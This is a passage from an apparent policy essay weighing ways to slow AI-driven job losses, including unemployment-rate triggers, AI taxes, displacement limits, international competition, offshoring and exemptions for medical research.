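| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | U-4 above 5% | Higher AI tax | Around the end of 2007 |
| Schatz's plan | Above 5.5% for two quarters | Automatic government response | End of 2008 |
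| Wyden's bill | 8.5% | 52 weeks of benefits | March 2009 |
| Anthropic's second tier | About 10% | Longer benefits, slower displacement | October 2009 |

Whether a false alarm matters depends on the response. Someone who loses her job because a bank failed needs money as much as someone replaced by AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for supporting workers who lose their jobs for any reason, which also means officials don't have to decide whether AI was the cause. Raising a tax on AI in an ordinary recession is harder to justify, though the bill would spend the money on creating jobs when they were scarce. The Treasury could also suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, according to PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker.

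Firm-level limits on displacement would do the most damage in a false alarm, when AI had not caused the recession. A furniture maker that had lost a third of its customers might go bankrupt if it could not cut staff. But Briggs found that employers have automated routine jobs fastest during ordinary recessions, so a limit that applied only to firms with steady or rising sales might do some good even in a false alarm.

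The unemployment rate can also understate hardship because it leaves out people who stop looking for work. In a workforce of 100 million with 4 million unemployed, the rate rises to 7 percent if 3 million more people lose their jobs and keep looking. If 2 million of those 3 million stop looking, it rises only to 5.1 percent, which would not activate Schatz's plan. The U-4 measure would count some of the people who stopped looking, but not a clerk who had taken early retirement.

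Falling wages would not set off any of the four triggers. If pay adjusts immediately in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, office workers earn far less than they would have without AI, but few of them are unemployed. Anthropic recognises this problem and wants governments to monitor wages, workforce participation and labour's share of national income as well. But it does not say what level of any of these should prompt a response, so wages could collapse without a government being obliged to act.

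A trigger could instead respond to how quickly unemployment changes. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments to households whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. If unemployment started at 4.0 percent, payments would begin at about 4.5 percent, long before most of the other triggers would take effect. This trigger would also produce more false alarms. Unemployment crossed Sahm's threshold in the summer of 2024 without a recession.

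Measures of change have a different weakness if displacement is permanent. America's extended unemployment benefits programme generally requires a state's unemployment rate to be higher than in the previous two years. When unemployment stayed high after 2008, states were about to lose the extra benefits because the rate had stopped rising, and Congress had to let them compare it with an earlier year. A good system would probably use the speed of change to start a response and the level of hardship to decide when to end it.

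### Companies that slow down alone

The signatories of the July letter worked for competing companies and acknowledged that none of those companies could easily slow down alone. Anthropic has tried to a limited extent, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks and using the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. But it set its waiting period at 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors. Anthropic had sold shares to the public earlier that month. Amodei replies that even 14 days stops a new model from immediately working on the next one, and that the company may lengthen the wait.

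Companies could agree on a common pace. In September the sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called for a jointly negotiated framework that outsiders could verify, because they thought AI was likely to move faster than government (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. A law that applied to every frontier company would avoid both the legal risk and the risk of falling behind competitors, at least within a single country.

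Limits on replacing workers with AI don't restrain new companies that start with few employees, even if the limits apply to every company. Suppose two insurers each employ 1,000 people to handle claims, and a law stops both from replacing more than 50 of them a year. A new insurer with 40 employees and a lot of AI can comply without changing anything, because it has no one to replace. If it can charge 20 percent less, the older insurers will lose their customers and eventually go bankrupt, and their employees will lose their jobs anyway. An AI tax would handle this better, because the new insurer would pay more of it than the old ones. But the tax would have to be much higher than 3 percent to make a difference, and it would then affect every other use of AI too.

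### Rival countries and work that moves abroad

A country that slows down alone faces the same problem as a company that does. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing their lead to China, whose open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) are catching up. An abrupt slowdown could also cause some economic turbulence itself. About 40 percent of the American stock market's value depends on expectations about AI, so if a slowdown cut that portion by 30 percent, the whole market would fall by about 12 percent.

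Leicht thinks America's lead is now large enough for the government to act without China. Amodei also believes there is room for reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as limiting chip exports. How long a slowdown could last depends on the size of the lead. With a six-month lead, American companies could lose six months in total before China caught up, assuming China didn't slow down too. A longer slowdown would need an agreement with China, and neither country yet has a reliable way to check that the other is keeping to one.

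Slowing displacement is safer in this respect, because a country can protect its accountants without falling behind in AI research. But some of the work can move abroad. If a call costs $5 to handle with American staff and $1 with AI, a limit on replacing call-centre workers gives companies a reason to hire a contractor in Manila who uses AI there. The American workers would still lose their jobs, and the country would lose the business too. The House bill taxes some transactions between related companies, which would make it harder for an AI company to avoid the tax by selling through a subsidiary, but it would not obviously stop a customer from buying the finished work from an independent foreign firm.

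Governments could charge for the AI used in imported services, much as the EU now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making steel. The AI charge would be harder to calculate, because inspectors can estimate a steel mill's emissions but nobody can tell from a legal memo how much AI was used to write it. Smaller countries would also risk retaliation. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

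Work that has to happen locally is much easier to protect. A benefits office, a school or a hospital can't send most of its work abroad, and governments run or pay for many of these. A government could decide how fast its own offices replace people with AI. That would leave out software, accounting and customer service, where AI may displace people soonest.

### Protections that never end

Temporary protection has a poor record of ending on schedule. In 1961 a group of governments agreed to limit cotton textile imports for one year, to give factories in rich countries time to adjust. They replaced the agreement with longer and broader ones, and the last quotas ended only in 2005.

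Temporary protection can end on time. In 1983 the United States put a tariff of more than 45 percent on large imported motorcycles to help Harley-Davidson, scheduled to fall each year for five years. The company recovered and asked the government to remove the tariff a year early. It helped that there was only one main beneficiary, that everyone knew the schedule, and that Harley-Davidson could become competitive again. Workers whose jobs AI can do more cheaply every year may never become competitive again.

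The House tax would fall when unemployment fell, but never below its starting rates of 2 and 3 percent, so part of it is permanent. Anthropic's limits on displacement have no end date. Even if they were set to lapse when unemployment fell, they could become permanent, because unemployment would stay high if AI permanently reduced the demand for human work. The limits would then remain even though they could no longer help people into new jobs. A fixed schedule that tightened or loosened the limits regardless of unemployment would be more reliable. Legislators would then have to pass a new law to continue the protection, although the textile agreements show that they might well do so.

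### Keeping medicine moving

People who expect AI to cure diseases will want to slow job losses without slowing research, and some policies allow this much better than others. Requiring a wait before a new model can help build its successor lets medical researchers use the model in the meantime, but it delays the next one for everybody. A token tax applies at the same rate to a laboratory looking for cancer drugs and a company replacing its sales staff. At the 3 percent rate, a laboratory that spent $10 million a year on AI would pay up to $300,000 more, depending on how much of the tax the seller passed on. Legislators could refund that money, but other industries would ask for refunds too.

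The House bill is more selective about open-weight models. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company running such a model pays the tax only if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs, so a drug laboratory would usually pay nothing. But a company could claim that it installed the model to improve service and that the later staff cuts were a coincidence. New York's experience with its layoff form suggests that companies will not volunteer the real reason. The exemption also gives companies a reason to prefer open-weight models, many of which are Chinese.

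Staffing rules interfere least with research, because a laboratory that uses AI to discover drugs usually has no large group of workers to dismiss. They could still slow research indirectly by reducing AI companies' revenue. If a third of that revenue came from replacing workers, and a policy halved that part, total revenue would fall by a sixth, leaving less money to develop the next model.

In some parts of medicine, the benefit of AI comes from needing fewer workers. A hospital that uses AI to check its radiologists' work can find more tumours without dismissing anyone, and a limit on layoffs would not prevent this. But a poor county that can't afford a radiologist needs AI that works without one, and so does a health service that wants to halve the price of a scan. Better-designed rules can protect research from a policy meant for call centres, but they can't make care much cheaper while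 preserving every job that adds to its cost.
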